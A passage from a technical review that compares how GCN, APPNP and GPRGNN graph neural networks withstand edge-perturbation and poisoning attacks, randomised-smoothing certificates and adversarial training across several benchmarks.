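- Does the budget limit changes at each node as well as in the whole graph, and how did they count the edges?
- Does the table give clean accuracy and the accuracy of a plain network?
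- Did every model get the same extras, such as self-training, and did the testers repeat the test on several splits and graphs?

The benchmarks of 2025 and 2026 only partly meet these standards. Lei, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning*, tested GCN, APPNP, GPRGNN and many defences on ten graphs whose nodes carry text. They used inductive splits for evasion attacks and transductive splits for poisoning attacks, citing the memorisation problem. They tuned the models on validation data and repeated nearly all experiments on three random splits.

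Their main results nevertheless come from transfer attacks. For evasion, they computed attacks that changed 20% of the edges, using a GCN that represented each text by the words it contained, and then tested every model on the altered graphs. For poisoning, they changed 30% of the edges using a rule of thumb similar to DICE. They describe no limit on the changes at each node.

Additional experiments by Lei and colleagues show how much a transfer attack can underestimate a model's vulnerability, even when the attacker and defender both use GCN. On Cora, a GCN with text features from the language model MiniLM scored 72.4% when the attacker computed the changes with word counts, and 63.0% when the attacker also used MiniLM. They also adapted an attack to GNNGuard, a defence that drops edges between dissimilar nodes. The attack worked best when restricted to node pairs just similar enough to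 pass GNNGuard's filter. They did not design attacks for APPNP or GPRGNN. According to their survey, two other robustness studies from 2025, *TrustGLM* and one by Olatunji and colleagues, ran evasion tests in the transductive setting and included no adaptive attacks.

The 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues sets a stricter budget of one change per target, which leaves much less room for an attack to replace a target's neighbourhood or change its correct label. It also includes heterophilic graphs and covers more than evasion attacks against many nodes at once, which were the focus of the earlier *Graph Robustness Benchmark*. But it does not include APPNP or GPRGNN, so it cannot show how their propagation rules compare with GCN's.

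Of the tests that include all three models, the 2023 adversarial-training study by Gosch and colleagues still comes closest to meeting all these requirements. It combines adaptive attacks, inductive splits and both kinds of budget, and it reports the effect of self-training separately. Its main weaknesses are that it averages over only three splits and that its accuracy tables for the citation graphs leave out a plain network.

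## How far the architectures differ without adversarial training

With ordinary training, GCN usually loses more accuracy to edge attacks than APPNP or GPRGNN does. The gap is often only a few points when the attacker targets each model directly, but it can exceed 40 points in certificates and transfer attacks. Whether APPNP or GPRGNN is more robust varies by test.

### Attacks computed on each model

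The fairest comparison comes from the 2023 tests by Gosch and colleagues. The table shows GCN's accuracy when the LR-BCD attack could change 10% or 25% of the edges, and how many percentage points higher APPNP and GPRGNN scored. APPNP's restart probability was 0.1.

| Graph | GCN, clean | GCN, 10% | GCN, 25% | APPNP's lead, 10% / 25% | GPRGNN's lead, 10% / 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 72.0 | 54.7 | 45.3 | 1.7 / 3.0 | 4.2 / 5.5 |
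| Cora | 79.9 | 60.8 | 47.9 | 2.4 / 7.2 | 8.5 / 13.8 |
| Cora-ML | 82.5 | 59.2 | 48.5 | 5.3 / 7.0 | 5.6 / 8.6 |
| PubMed | 77.4 | 60.4 | 52.8 | 1.7 / 2.4 | 0.7 / 1.2 |
| WikiCS | 74.6 | 42.5 | 35.4 | no result | 10.3 / 14.3 |
| Squirrel | 42.0 | 20.1 | 15.8 | no result | 9.7 / 12.6 |

Four citation graphs, two attacks (LR-BCD and PR-BCD) and three budgets (5%, 10% and 25%) give 24 comparisons. GPRGNN beat GCN in all of them and APPNP beat GCN in 23. GPRGNN led GCN by 5.0 points on average and APPNP led it by 2.8, but part of each lead existed before the attack. GCN lost about 23 points on average, while GPRGNN lost roughly a seventh less than that and APPNP about a tenth less.

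Each figure averages three random splits, so the uncertainty is large. On Citeseer, GPRGNN's 4.2-point lead has a standard error of 2.7. With three splits, a 95% confidence interval extends about 4.3 standard errors to either side, which gives a range of −7 to +16 points for the true lead. The evidence is stronger on Cora, where GPRGNN's two leads have standard errors of 0.1 and 1.4, and on Cora-ML, where both models are clearly ahead of GCN. The 24 comparisons also overlap, since each trained model appears in six of them.

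APPNP's small lead roughly matches the four-node example, where one hostile edge left the target with a margin of 0.265 under APPNP and 0.25 under two linear GCN steps. Hou and colleagues found no clear lead for APPNP in their tests of RUNG.

GPRGNN beat APPNP in 21 of the 24 comparisons, and all three exceptions came from LR-BCD on PubMed. It was also ahead on OGB arXiv, by 1.3 points on the clean graph and by 1.3 to 3.9 under attack. So learning the coefficients seems to help slightly even without adversarial training. The reason is not obvious, since ordinary training does not reward robustness.

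On WikiCS and Squirrel the gap is much wider, although GPRGNN started about two points behind GCN on both. GCN may fall so steeply on WikiCS partly because a budget set as a share of the edges allows more changes per node in a dense graph. The version of WikiCS in Lei and colleagues' 2025 benchmark has 11,701 nodes and 215,863 edges, so a 10% budget allows almost two changes per node. In their version of Citeseer, it allows one change for every seven nodes. But this doesn't explain why GPRGNN falls so much less under the same budget.

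A model that scores higher under attack can also lose more accuracy. Gosch and colleagues generated artificial graphs in which links between the two classes were about four times as likely as links within a class. On the clean graph, GPRGNN scored 86.5% and GCN 62.0%. After LR-BCD changed 10% of the edges, GPRGNN scored 67.3% and GCN 51.5%, losses of 19.2 and 10.5 points. Both models then scored below the 77% or so that the best possible classifier would reach if it ignored the edges. That figure follows from the features, which come from two bell curves with centres 1.5 standard deviations apart.

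Weak attacks reveal little of the difference between the models. On Citeseer, GPRGNN was about two points ahead of GCN under the simple DICE attack at both 10% and 25%. Under PGD, a gradient attack that optimizes over all pairs of nodes at once, GPRGNN was 5.3 points ahead at 10% and 11.2 at 25%.

### Certificates from random noise

For their randomised smoothing certificates, Gosch and colleagues took a majority vote on each node's class over 100,000 noisy copies of the graph. In each copy, they deleted each edge with probability p₋ = 0.6 and linked each unlinked pair of nodes with probability p₊ = 0.01.

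We can work out how large a majority the guarantee requires without knowing how the model works. Suppose an attacker adds one edge. In noisy copies of the original graph, that pair of nodes is unlinked 99% of the time. In noisy copies of the attacked graph it is unlinked only 60% of the time, because the new edge survives deletion with probability 0.4. Every other pair behaves the same way in both cases. The worst possibility is that all the votes for the winning class come from copies without the new edge, since those become rarer. If the class had a share p of the votes before the attack, it therefore keeps at least

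p × 0.6 / 0.99 = 0.606 p.

This is more than half if p is above 82.5%. Applying the same argument to other changes gives the second column below. The remaining columns show certified accuracy on Citeseer, which is the share of test nodes that the vote classifies correctly with a large enough majority. Because the votes are a sample, the guarantee holds with 95% confidence.

| Changes by the attacker | Majority needed | GCN, % | APPNP, % | GPRGNN, % |
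|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | most votes | 38.3 | 47.2 | 56.2 |
| 1 deleted edge | 69.7% | 25.2 | 44.2 | 52.0 |
| 1 added edge | 82.5% | 15.6 | 41.8 | 50.2 |
| 5 deleted edges | 95.9% | 4.8 | 36.4 | 46.1 |
| 3 added edges | 99.0% | 1.7 | 32.9 | 44.1 |
| 4 added edges | 99.95% | 0.0 | 26.6 | 37.5 |

Added edges are harder to certify than deleted ones because the noise rarely adds any given edge, whereas it deletes most of the real ones. The certificate otherwise depends only on how lopsided a model's votes are, so changes that require the same majority give the same certified accuracy. For example, two added edges and seven deleted ones both require a majority of about 98.5%, and GCN's certified accuracy is 1.9% in both cases.

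The noise overwhelms GCN, so its votes are not lopsided. Even without an attack, its accuracy on Citeseer falls from 72.0% on the intact graph to 38.3% in the vote. The noise has a 1% chance of linking each pair of nodes, and every node forms a pair with every other node in the graph. On Cora-ML, with 2,810 nodes, the noise gives each node about 28 false neighbours and leaves it about 2.3 of its 5.7 real ones. On Citeseer, it adds about 21 false neighbours per node, if the tests used the common extract with 2,110 nodes.

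A rough calculation shows why APPNP withstands random edges better. In a graph where every node has 30 neighbours, almost all of them random, two linear GCN steps put about 3% of the weight on a node's own logits, while APPNP puts about 11% there, mostly because of the restart. APPNP's later steps also average over nearly the whole graph, so they contribute almost the same amount in every noisy copy. If the nodes' margins are independent and similar in size, a node's own contribution under APPNP is about six times the random variation from its neighbours, but under the two GCN steps they are about equal. The restart thus helps much more against random edges than against a single edge an attacker has chosen carefully.

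These certificates offer little practical protection, though. Plain networks, which edge changes cannot affect, scored above 60% on Citeseer in the earlier poisoning tests, well above GPRGNN's 44.1% for three added edges. All three models' guarantees here are trivial by the standard proposed in the 2026 work on voting certificates.

The ranking of APPNP and GPRGNN also depends on the graph:

| Certified accuracy for 3 added edges, % | GCN | APPNP | GPRGNN |
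|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 1.7 | 32.9 | 44.1 |
| Cora | 12.3 | 41.2 | 37.7 |
| Cora-ML | 8.8 | 42.6 | 47.4 |

On Cora, APPNP has a stronger certificate than GPRGNN, but the difference is smaller than the standard errors. Under LR-BCD, GPRGNN beat APPNP by more than six points at both the 10% and 25% budgets. Zhu and colleagues also found stronger certificates for APPNP on Cora, by a wider margin, but they probably used a larger restart probability.

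Training settings can affect robustness more than the choice between APPNP and GPRGNN. With ordinary training, ChebNetII's certified accuracy for three added edges was 57.3% on Citeseer, 13 points higher than GPRGNN's. ChebNetII may have handled noise better because it was trained with heavy dropout on the graph, which APPNP and GPRGNN lacked.

### Ten graphs with text

The 2025 benchmark by Lei and colleagues covers more kinds of graph, including shopping sites and social networks, but its attacks are a weaker test of the worst case. Its evasion attacks changed 20% of the edges and targeted a GCN that used word counts as features, which puts GCN at a disadvantage. The benchmark also varied the text encoder, which turns each node's text into numerical features. The encoders included MiniLM, RoBERTa and Mistral-7B, language models of increasing size.

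| Average accuracy on ten attacked graphs, % | GCN | APPNP | GPRGNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 42.8 | 58.1 | 62.5 |
| MiniLM | 59.2 | 69.6 | 69.5 |
| RoBERTa | 60.0 | 69.6 | 71.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.7 | 69.8 | 70.1 |

On the clean graphs, GCN was slightly more accurate than APPNP and GPRGNN, with both word-count and RoBERTa features. After the attack, it was about 10 to 20 percentage points less accurate. Much of this gap comes from WikiCS, where GCN with RoBERTa scored 31.5% after the attack, compared with 74.4% for GPRGNN and 76.5% for APPNP. The most extreme case was GCN with word counts on Instagram, a graph of users in two classes, where accuracy fell from 63.1% to 7.1%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing.

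The same attack sometimes helped another model. On Reddit, GPRGNN's accuracy with word counts rose from 60.0% to 64.2%. An attacker targeting GPRGNN could have kept its accuracy lower by leaving the graph unchanged, so these scores are weak evidence of how far a direct attack could reduce it. Lei and colleagues also tried attacks that used the same encoder as the defender, and GCN's accuracy on WikiCS with RoBERTa fell further, from 31.5% to 20.9%. They did not report this test for APPNP or GPRGNN.

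The encoder also changes the ranking. GPRGNN beat APPNP on eight of the ten graphs with word counts, but APPNP was ahead on six with MiniLM. A likely reason is the way Lei and colleagues tuned APPNP's restart probability, choosing from 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9 by validation accuracy. The same values set GPRGNN's starting coefficients. When a better encoder makes a node's own features more informative, this tuning can favour a larger restart probability, which also protects better against false edges.

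A separate attack on the texts supports this explanation. The language model GPT-4o-mini rewrote the texts of 40% of the test nodes so that they no longer suited the correct class. A model that relies heavily on each node's own features should suffer more from this attack and less from false edges. The results on Cora follow that pattern closely:

| Points lost on Cora | Edges, word counts | Texts, word counts | Edges, RoBERTa | Texts, RoBERTa |
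|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 19.9 | 3.3 | 14.5 | 6.6 |
| APPNP | 17.1 | 6.2 | 3.7 | 25.5 |
| GPRGNN | 12.1 | 9.8 | 7.0 | 20.0 |

With either encoder, the model that lost the least to edge changes lost the most to rewritten texts. APPNP's results depended on the encoder. With word counts, it behaved much like GCN, as expected with a restart probability of 0.1. With RoBERTa, it lost almost nothing to false edges but 25.5 points to rewritten texts. If only the nodes with new texts were affected, APPNP misclassified about three-quarters of those it had previously classified correctly, and GCN about a fifth.

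The pattern extends beyond Cora. With RoBERTa features, GCN's average rank against rewritten texts was 2.5 among 13 models, while APPNP and GPRGNN both averaged 10.25. Models that better withstand edge changes can therefore be more vulnerable when attackers can also write the text, as spammers and fake sellers can.

### Poisoning

For poisoning, Lei and colleagues used a simple rule similar to DICE that favors low-degree nodes and edges involving training nodes. They describe the budget as 30% of the edges, but their detailed results give it as 20%. The table shows accuracy with RoBERTa features after training on the altered graph, with clean accuracy in brackets. History is a graph of books sold online.

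| Accuracy after poisoning, % | GCN | APPNP | GPRGNN | EvenNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 69.6 (84.0) | 80.6 (85.0) | 79.9 (85.1) | 80.8 (84.1) |
| PubMed | 78.4 (87.4) | 88.2 (89.1) | 87.4 (89.1) | 88.9 (89.0) |
| History | 68.5 (83.6) | 83.7 (84.4) | 82.7 (84.1) | 84.1 (83.9) |
| Reddit | 52.8 (63.4) | 59.6 (63.8) | 68.6 (63.7) | 68.7 (63.2) |
| Instagram | 63.9 (66.7) | 66.2 (67.5) | 73.2 (67.3) | 81.1 (67.1) |

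The attack had almost no effect on Citeseer or WikiCS, where even GCN kept its clean accuracy. In the poisoning tests, EvenNet, APPNP and GPRGNN had better average ranks than GCN across the seven graphs with each of the three encoders.

But the results for Reddit and Instagram are misleading, because poisoning raised the accuracy of GPRGNN and EvenNet on both. Each graph has only two classes. When an attacker deletes edges within classes and adds edges between them, a new edge becomes a strong sign that its endpoints belong to different classes. GPRGNN can use this through negative coefficients, and EvenNet can use it because a neighbour's neighbour then tends to share a node's class. EvenNet gained 14 points on Instagram, which suggests that the attack used the true labels of test nodes and so leaked them into the graph.

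On the other five graphs, APPNP beat GPRGNN in 12 of 15 comparisons, though always by less than two points. APPNP's coefficients are fixed, so its slight lead means that flexibility can't be the main reason these models succeed, though Lei and colleagues credit their flexible use of more distant neighbours. The choice of restart probability, α, may matter more. Under poisoning, the validation data come from the altered graph, so tuning can raise α in response to the attack.

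Tests with Metattack give a less consistent picture. Wang, in *Spectrally unstable nodes drive reliability failures in graph learning*, tested undefended GCN and GPRGNN, and the results can be set beside those of Zhu and colleagues and of the 2022 EvenNet paper:

| GPRGNN's lead over GCN under Metattack, points | Zhu and colleagues | EvenNet paper | Wang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | +16.3 | +12.5 | +13.0 |
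| Citeseer | −14.1 | +7.6 | −4.1 |

Under Metattack, GPRGNN was at least 12 points ahead of GCN on Cora in all three studies, but behind it on Citeseer in two of them. Under Nettack, the two models were close. Wang measured 60.3% for GPRGNN and 62.4% for GCN on Cora, and 58.5% for GPRGNN and 53.6% for GCN on Citeseer. Zhu and colleagues had found GPRGNN ahead by three to four points on both graphs. GPRGNN's advantage over GCN under poisoning is therefore well supported for Metattack on Cora, but not in general.

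To see which nodes fail, Wang scored each node by how strongly the model distorts its relations with the nodes around it, then sorted the test nodes into ten equal groups by score. For GCN on Citeseer, Metattack caused 33 times as many new errors in the most distorted group as in the least distorted one. For GPRGNN the ratio was only 2.1. On Cora the ratios were 8.6 for GCN and 5.1 for GPRGNN. The ratio of 33 may depend on a handful of errors in the least distorted group, but GPRGNN's failures were spread more evenly than GCN's on both graphs.

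Leaving the most distorted nodes out of training and predicting their classes afterwards from the remaining nodes helped both models. Average accuracy over the two graphs and two attacks rose from 58.4% to 67.7% for GCN and from 61.3% to 70.1% for GPRGNN. The defence added about nine points to each model, about three times the original gap between them.

Even routine training choices can have effects of this size. When Lei and colleagues poisoned Cora with their simple rule, GCN scored 61.3% without validation data and 70.3% with it. Under Metattack, it scored 75.1% and 77.9%. Zhu and colleagues measured 32.0% for GCN on Cora under Metattack. Differences in budgets, data splits and training can therefore change GCN's score by more than 45 points, more than the gap between any two of the three models in any of these poisoning tests.

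## What adversarial training adds to each architecture

The robustness that Gosch and colleagues reported in 2023 came from both self-training and adversarial training. To separate their effects, each cell in the table gives three results, for normal training, self-training alone, and self-training plus adversarial training. The numbers are points above a normally trained GCN when LR-BCD could change 25% of the edges. For the third result, the models trained against LR-BCD with a budget of 20%.

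| Points above normal GCN | Citeseer | Cora | Cora-ML | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0 / 9.2 / 10.9 | 0 / 9.4 / 10.4 | 0 / 7.3 / 10.9 | 0 / 5.1 / 7.9 |
| APPNP | 3.0 / 8.7 / 11.1 | 7.2 / 13.4 / 14.7 | 7.0 / 10.1 / 12.9 | 2.4 / 7.3 / 11.2 |
| GPRGNN | 5.5 / 18.4 / 24.8 | 13.8 / 19.7 / 22.1 | 8.6 / 17.0 / 25.9 | 1.2 / 9.0 / 21.9 |

Most of the improvement in GCN and APPNP came from self-training, and adversarial training added only 1.0 to 3.9 points. For GPRGNN, it added between 2.4 points on Cora and 12.9 on PubMed. Adversarial training accounted for about a third of GPRGNN's total improvement on Citeseer and Cora, half on Cora-ML and three-fifths on PubMed. The smaller gains are uncertain because the results come from three splits. On Citeseer, GPRGNN's results with and without adversarial training both have standard errors of 4.2 points, so the 6.4-point gain could be partly chance.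 The gain on PubMed is much larger than its standard errors.

Self-training probably helps because it gives the network far more examples. On Cora, the number of labelled nodes rises from 140 to about 2,000, although most of the labels are another model's predictions.

The 2023 tables do not include adversarial training alone, so they show only what it adds after self-training. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks via Graph Subspace Energy Optimization* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tested it without self-training on Citeseer. Under LR-BCD at 25%, it raised APPNP's accuracy from 56.0% to 57.8% and GPRGNN's from 45.1% to 53.8%. GPRGNN gained more but still finished behind APPNP because it started much lower. Even on the clean graph, GPRGNN's accuracy was only about 60% in this test, almost 15 points lower than in the 2023 tests.

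### Attacks with only a global budget

The difference between fixed and trainable propagation is clearer under PR-BCD. This table shows how many points adversarial training added to self-training when PR-BCD was used both in training and in the 25% test.

| Points added | GCN | APPNP | ChebNetII | GPRGNN | GAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | −1.7 | 0.6 | 9.4 | 6.7 | 11.8 |
| Cora | 0.4 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 5.5 | 16.9 |
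| Cora-ML | 0.4 | 0.9 | 5.0 | 14.1 | 15.0 |
| PubMed | 2.4 | 3.1 | no result | 18.0 | 10.7 |

Adversarial training barely helped GCN and APPNP, but it helped the three models that can adjust their propagation a lot. This is the best support in the 2023 data for the view that a model needs flexibility to benefit from it.

GAT gained the most on three of the four graphs. At the 25% budget, adversarially trained GAT beat GCN on all four graphs under PR-BCD, by 14 points on Citeseer, but finished slightly behind it under LR-BCD. Gosch and colleagues wrote that adversarially trained GAT is no more robust than GCN, which at this budget is true only under LR-BCD. GAT started much weaker than GPRGNN and never caught up with it.

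ChebNetII's results fit the theory less well under LR-BCD. Adversarial training added 4.4 points on Citeseer and 4.2 on Cora-ML but subtracted 1.7 on Cora. The average gain across these three graphs is about the same as for GCN and APPNP. ChebNetII also lost clean accuracy on Cora, with a standard error of almost ten points, so training may have failed on one of the three splits.

On Cora, Cora-ML and PubMed, GPRGNN trained on PR-BCD was more robust to both attacks at the 25% budget than GPRGNN trained on LR-BCD. On Citeseer, each version was the more robust of the two against the attack it trained on. The version trained on LR-BCD kept more accuracy on the clean graph, scoring 82.4% on Cora compared with 79.9% for the version trained on PR-BCD. Training on PR-BCD also helped against PGD, a different search method, raising GPRGNN's accuracy on Citeseer from 57.6% to 64.8% at the 25% budget.

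### Would a plain network do as well?

Adversarial training also greatly improved GPRGNN's certificates. The table shows the share of nodes for which the majority vote is correct and guaranteed not to change if three edges are added, first after normal training and then after self-training plus adversarial training with PR-BCD.

| Certified accuracy, % | GCN | APPNP | GPRGNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 1.7 → 11.8 | 32.9 → 42.7 | 44.1 → 70.7 |
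| Cora | 12.3 → 9.0 | 41.2 → 48.1 | 37.7 → 74.8 |
| Cora-ML | 8.8 → 11.6 | 42.6 → 47.4 | 47.4 → 79.0 |

GPRGNN's new figures are above the 59% to 68% that plain networks reached on these graphs in other studies, so by that comparison its guarantees are no longer trivial. However, those plain networks did not use self-training, which can also improve a network that ignores the edges.

The certificates roughly indicate how accurate such a network could be. The random noise obscures the real edges, so the vote depends mainly on each node's own features. On Cora, GPRGNN's vote was 76.4% accurate without an attack, and its certified accuracy for four added edges was 74.5%. The features alone therefore probably gave an accuracy of about 75% on Cora, 79% on Cora-ML and 70% on Citeseer. When PR-BCD changed 25% of the edges, the same trained models scored 66.3%, 69.0% and 64.3%, respectively.

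So a plain network trained on the same predicted labels might have beaten adversarially trained GPRGNN under the largest attacks. GPRGNN would still do better on clean graphs, by about three to eight points for the version trained on LR-BCD. These are inferences, because the 2023 tables for these graphs do not include a plain network. The result on the artificial heterophilic graphs is consistent with the first inference, since adversarially trained GPRGNN scored 67.0% under LR-BCD at 25%, while the features alone allow about 77%.

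### The large arXiv graph

Every training node in OGB arXiv has a label, so self-training cannot add anything. This makes the dataset a direct test of adversarial training, and the gains are much smaller. Gosch and colleagues trained APPNP and GPRGNN on it with a budget of 5%.

| Accuracy on arXiv, % | Clean | LR-BCD, 1% | LR-BCD, 10% | PR-BCD, 2% | PR-BCD, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPNP, normal | 70.6 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
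| APPNP, trained on LR-BCD | 68.2 | 63.1 | 54.0 | 60.3 | 50.4 |
| APPNP, trained on PR-BCD | 68.2 | 62.8 | 52.6 | 59.0 | 44.7 |
| GPRGNN, normal | 71.9 | 63.9 | 52.3 | 61.0 | 50.3 |
| GPRGNN, trained on LR-BCD | 70.9 | 64.4 | 53.5 | 59.8 | 48.4 |
| GPRGNN, trained on PR-BCD | 70.3 | 63.8 | 52.7 | 59.6 | 44.4 |

Adversarial training helped APPNP more than GPRGNN here, whereas on the smaller graphs it helped GPRGNN more. Under LR-BCD at 10%, APPNP gained 5.6 points and GPRGNN 1.2, which put APPNP slightly ahead. Training on PR-BCD made GPRGNN more vulnerable to that same attack, by 5.9 points at 10% and 1.4 points at 2%. Since 2% is well inside the training budget, the size of the test attack cannot fully explain this added vulnerability.

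Gosch and colleagues attribute the difference to the structure of the graph, where changing just 1% or 2% of the edges does considerable damage. The test also differed in other ways, including the full labels and the smaller training budget. The training attack may also have been weak, since twenty steps are few for a graph with 14 billion pairs of nodes. A model may learn to resist only the changes that such a short search finds.

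This is also the only graph on which they compare GPRGNN with a plain network in the text. After GPRGNN was trained with a 10% LR-BCD budget, an attacker needed twice as many changes to push its accuracy below the plain network's. The improvement looks smaller in the table because accuracy falls slowly at high budgets. Normally trained GPRGNN loses only 2.3 points as the LR-BCD budget doubles from 5% to 10%, so a gain of a point or two can greatly increase the number of edges an attacker must change.

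### Learning, or a badly chosen restart?

The comparison between APPNP and GPRGNN is seriously confounded because APPNP always used a restart probability of 0.1, a value that suits clean graphs. If attacks call for more weight on a node's own features, APPNP may have done badly because 0.1 is too low rather than because it cannot learn its coefficients. The 2025 benchmark of graphs with text, which allowed restart probabilities as high as 0.9, provides some support for this: under normal training, APPNP often matched or beat GPRGNN.

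APPNP cannot form the high-pass filters that GPRGNN learned from training on PR-BCD, because its coefficients are never negative. But a larger restart probability could give it the most important feature of those filters, a large γ_0.

GCN differs from GPRGNN in more than its filter. It transforms the features between propagation steps, has no direct path for a node's own features, and was trained with a dropout rate of 50%, compared with 20% for GPRGNN. Any of these could explain part of GCN's small gain from adversarial training.

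Several extra models, all trained with the same labels and attacks, would separate these causes:

| Model to add | Question it would answer |
|---|---|
| APPNP with restarts of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 | Was 0.1 simply a poor choice? |
| APPNP with one learned restart | Is a single adjustable number enough? |
| GPRGNN with its learned coefficients frozen and a new network for the logits | Must the filter and the logits adapt to the attack together? |
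| GPRGNN with coefficients fixed at (0, 0, 1) | How much does GCN lose by mixing features and propagation? |
| GCN with a direct path for each node's own features | Is that path what GCN lacks? |
| Plain network with self-training | Do the edges still help under attack? |

The restart should be chosen on attacked validation nodes, because clean validation would tend to favour low values again. If APPNP with a restart of 0.5 then matched GPRGNN, the coefficients' values would matter more than whether they are learned. Running every model with and without self-training would also show whether the two ingredients work better together than separately.

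### A partial replication

Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2024 with an inductive split and the same two attacks. The table shows accuracy under LR-BCD at 25%, first after normal training and then after adversarial training on LR-BCD. These results appear to include self-training, because a separate table gives results for Citeseer without it.

| Accuracy, % | GCN | APPNP | GPRGNN |
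|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 53.7 → 67.6 | 56.9 → 65.9 | 58.1 → 65.4 |
| Cora | 59.9 → 62.3 | 63.7 → 64.1 | 65.9 → 69.6 |
| Cora-ML | 67.5 → 71.4 | 73.1 → 74.6 | 63.7 → 68.9 |
| PubMed | 62.0 → 65.5 | 63.6 → 65.0 | 63.6 → 69.3 |
| WikiCS | 39.9 → 56.6 | 48.3 → 58.4 | 53.1 → 61.9 |

GPRGNN ranked first on Cora, PubMed and WikiCS but last on Citeseer and Cora-ML, although it had led both GCN and APPNP by 13 points or more on each of those two graphs in the 2023 tests. On average, GCN gained more from adversarial training than GPRGNN did, mainly because of Citeseer and WikiCS. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that a fixed filter prevents a model from benefiting from adversarial training.

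When the models were trained on PR-BCD and attacked with it at 25%, GPRGNN was the most accurate on four of the five graphs and just behind APPNP on Cora. Most of that lead did not come from adversarial training, which barely changed GPRGNN's accuracy on Citeseer and PubMed and lowered it from 65.6% to 63.1% on Cora. It raised GPRGNN's accuracy by two points on Cora-ML and by almost nine on WikiCS.

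In the replication, several clean accuracies have a standard deviation of exactly zero over ten runs, which suggests that those runs attacked one trained model repeatedly instead of training on new splits. If so, the stated errors are of little use for judging how the ranking might change on another split. The later results support GPRGNN's robustness on some graphs but do not reproduce its consistent lead.

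Results on artificial graphs with two classes supported flexible filters more clearly. On a heterophilic graph, adversarial training raised GPRGNN's accuracy under the LR-BCD attack at a 25% budget from 56.9% to 65.7%, while GCN's stayed near 54%. After this training, APPNP scored 49.49% on the clean graph and at every attack budget, almost certainly because it assigned every node to the same class.

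Liu and colleagues also changed how training creates the altered graphs. They noticed that attacks increase some of the adjacency matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches signals in different directions. Their method, AT-GSE, therefore alters graphs to raise both a chosen range of these values and the model's loss. Under LR-BCD at 25%, it lifted GPRGNN to 70.3% on Citeseer and 73.4% on Cora. The Citeseer result is about five points higher than with training on LR-BCD, and this gain is larger than the gaps between the three architectures on that dataset. On Cora-ML, APPNP with AT-GSE still beat GPRGNN, 74.9% to 69.3%.

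The graph-transformer tests by Foth and colleagues, published in a journal in 2025, did not include GPRGNN, so they do not replicate its result. They also used "free" adversarial training, which takes less computation. It replays each batch of graphs several times and updates both the attack and the model on every replay. Still, Graphormer's advantage over GCN appeared on both fake-news datasets, which fits GAT's results under PR-BCD.

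### What theory says about the limits

Adversarial training can also overfit, so that a model resists attacks on its training nodes but not on new ones. Cao, Li and colleagues, in *Adversarial Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2025), derived a bound on this gap for GCNs. Leaving out constant factors, it has the form

(ηKC)^T × (aε + KC/n).

Here η is the learning rate, K the number of layers, T the number of training steps, n the number of labelled nodes, and ε the size of the permitted change to the adjacency matrix. The quantity a measures how sensitive the loss is to such changes. C includes the norm of the propagation matrix raised to the power (K² + 3K − 2)/2, which is 4 for two layers and 8 for three. The theory therefore favours shallow networks and normalised propagation matrices. More labelled nodes reduce the second term but not the first.

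The bound is too loose to predict accuracy. If ηKC were 1.01, its leading factor would reach about nine trillion after 3,000 steps. Normalisation multiplies ε by 2/(d + 1), where d is the lowest degree in the graph. This equals 1 if any node has a single edge, as many do in citation graphs. The proof requires a smooth activation function, which excludes the usual ReLU. It also covers stacked layers with their own weights, not the ten weight-free propagation steps of APPNP and GPRGNN, so it cannot explain why one of those two gains more.

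Lee and Park (2025), in *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks*, criticise adversarial training more directly. They argue that it ties accuracy and robustness together in one model. If an attack leaves a share λ of the nodes unaffected, the training loss is

λ × (average loss on unaffected nodes) + (1 − λ) × (average loss on affected nodes).

The first part trains the model to use the clean graph, and the second trains it to resist changes. A larger training budget shifts weight to the second part and may include neighbourhoods altered so much that the original label no longer fits. A smaller budget preserves clean accuracy but leaves the model vulnerable to stronger attacks. *Boosting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks* (2024) similarly argues that adversarial training can teach a model incorrect information.

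The formula by itself does not prove a conflict, since it only divides one average into two. It also fits APPNP and GPRGNN poorly. A node counts as affected if any change lies within its reach, and with ten propagation steps a few changes can reach almost every node. λ would then be close to zero, yet these models can still classify clean graphs after adversarial training. On the four citation graphs in the 2023 tests, GPRGNN's clean accuracy after either kind of adversarial training was between 2.0 points lower and 1.7 points higher than after normal training. Self-training may hide some of the loss in accuracy. On arXiv, where self-training was not involved, APPNP lost 2.4 points and GPRGNN lost 1.0 to 1.6.

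Lee and Park propose training a "purifier" to restore randomly altered graphs, then giving the repaired graph to an ordinary classifier. The purifier combines several learned filters like GPRGNN's and corrects the graph over repeated steps. They report better robustness than earlier defences and prove that, under their assumptions, the repairs settle on a stable graph. But that graph may differ from the original, and an attacker who knows about the purifier can look for changes it fails to repair, as happened with SVD-GCN's filter.
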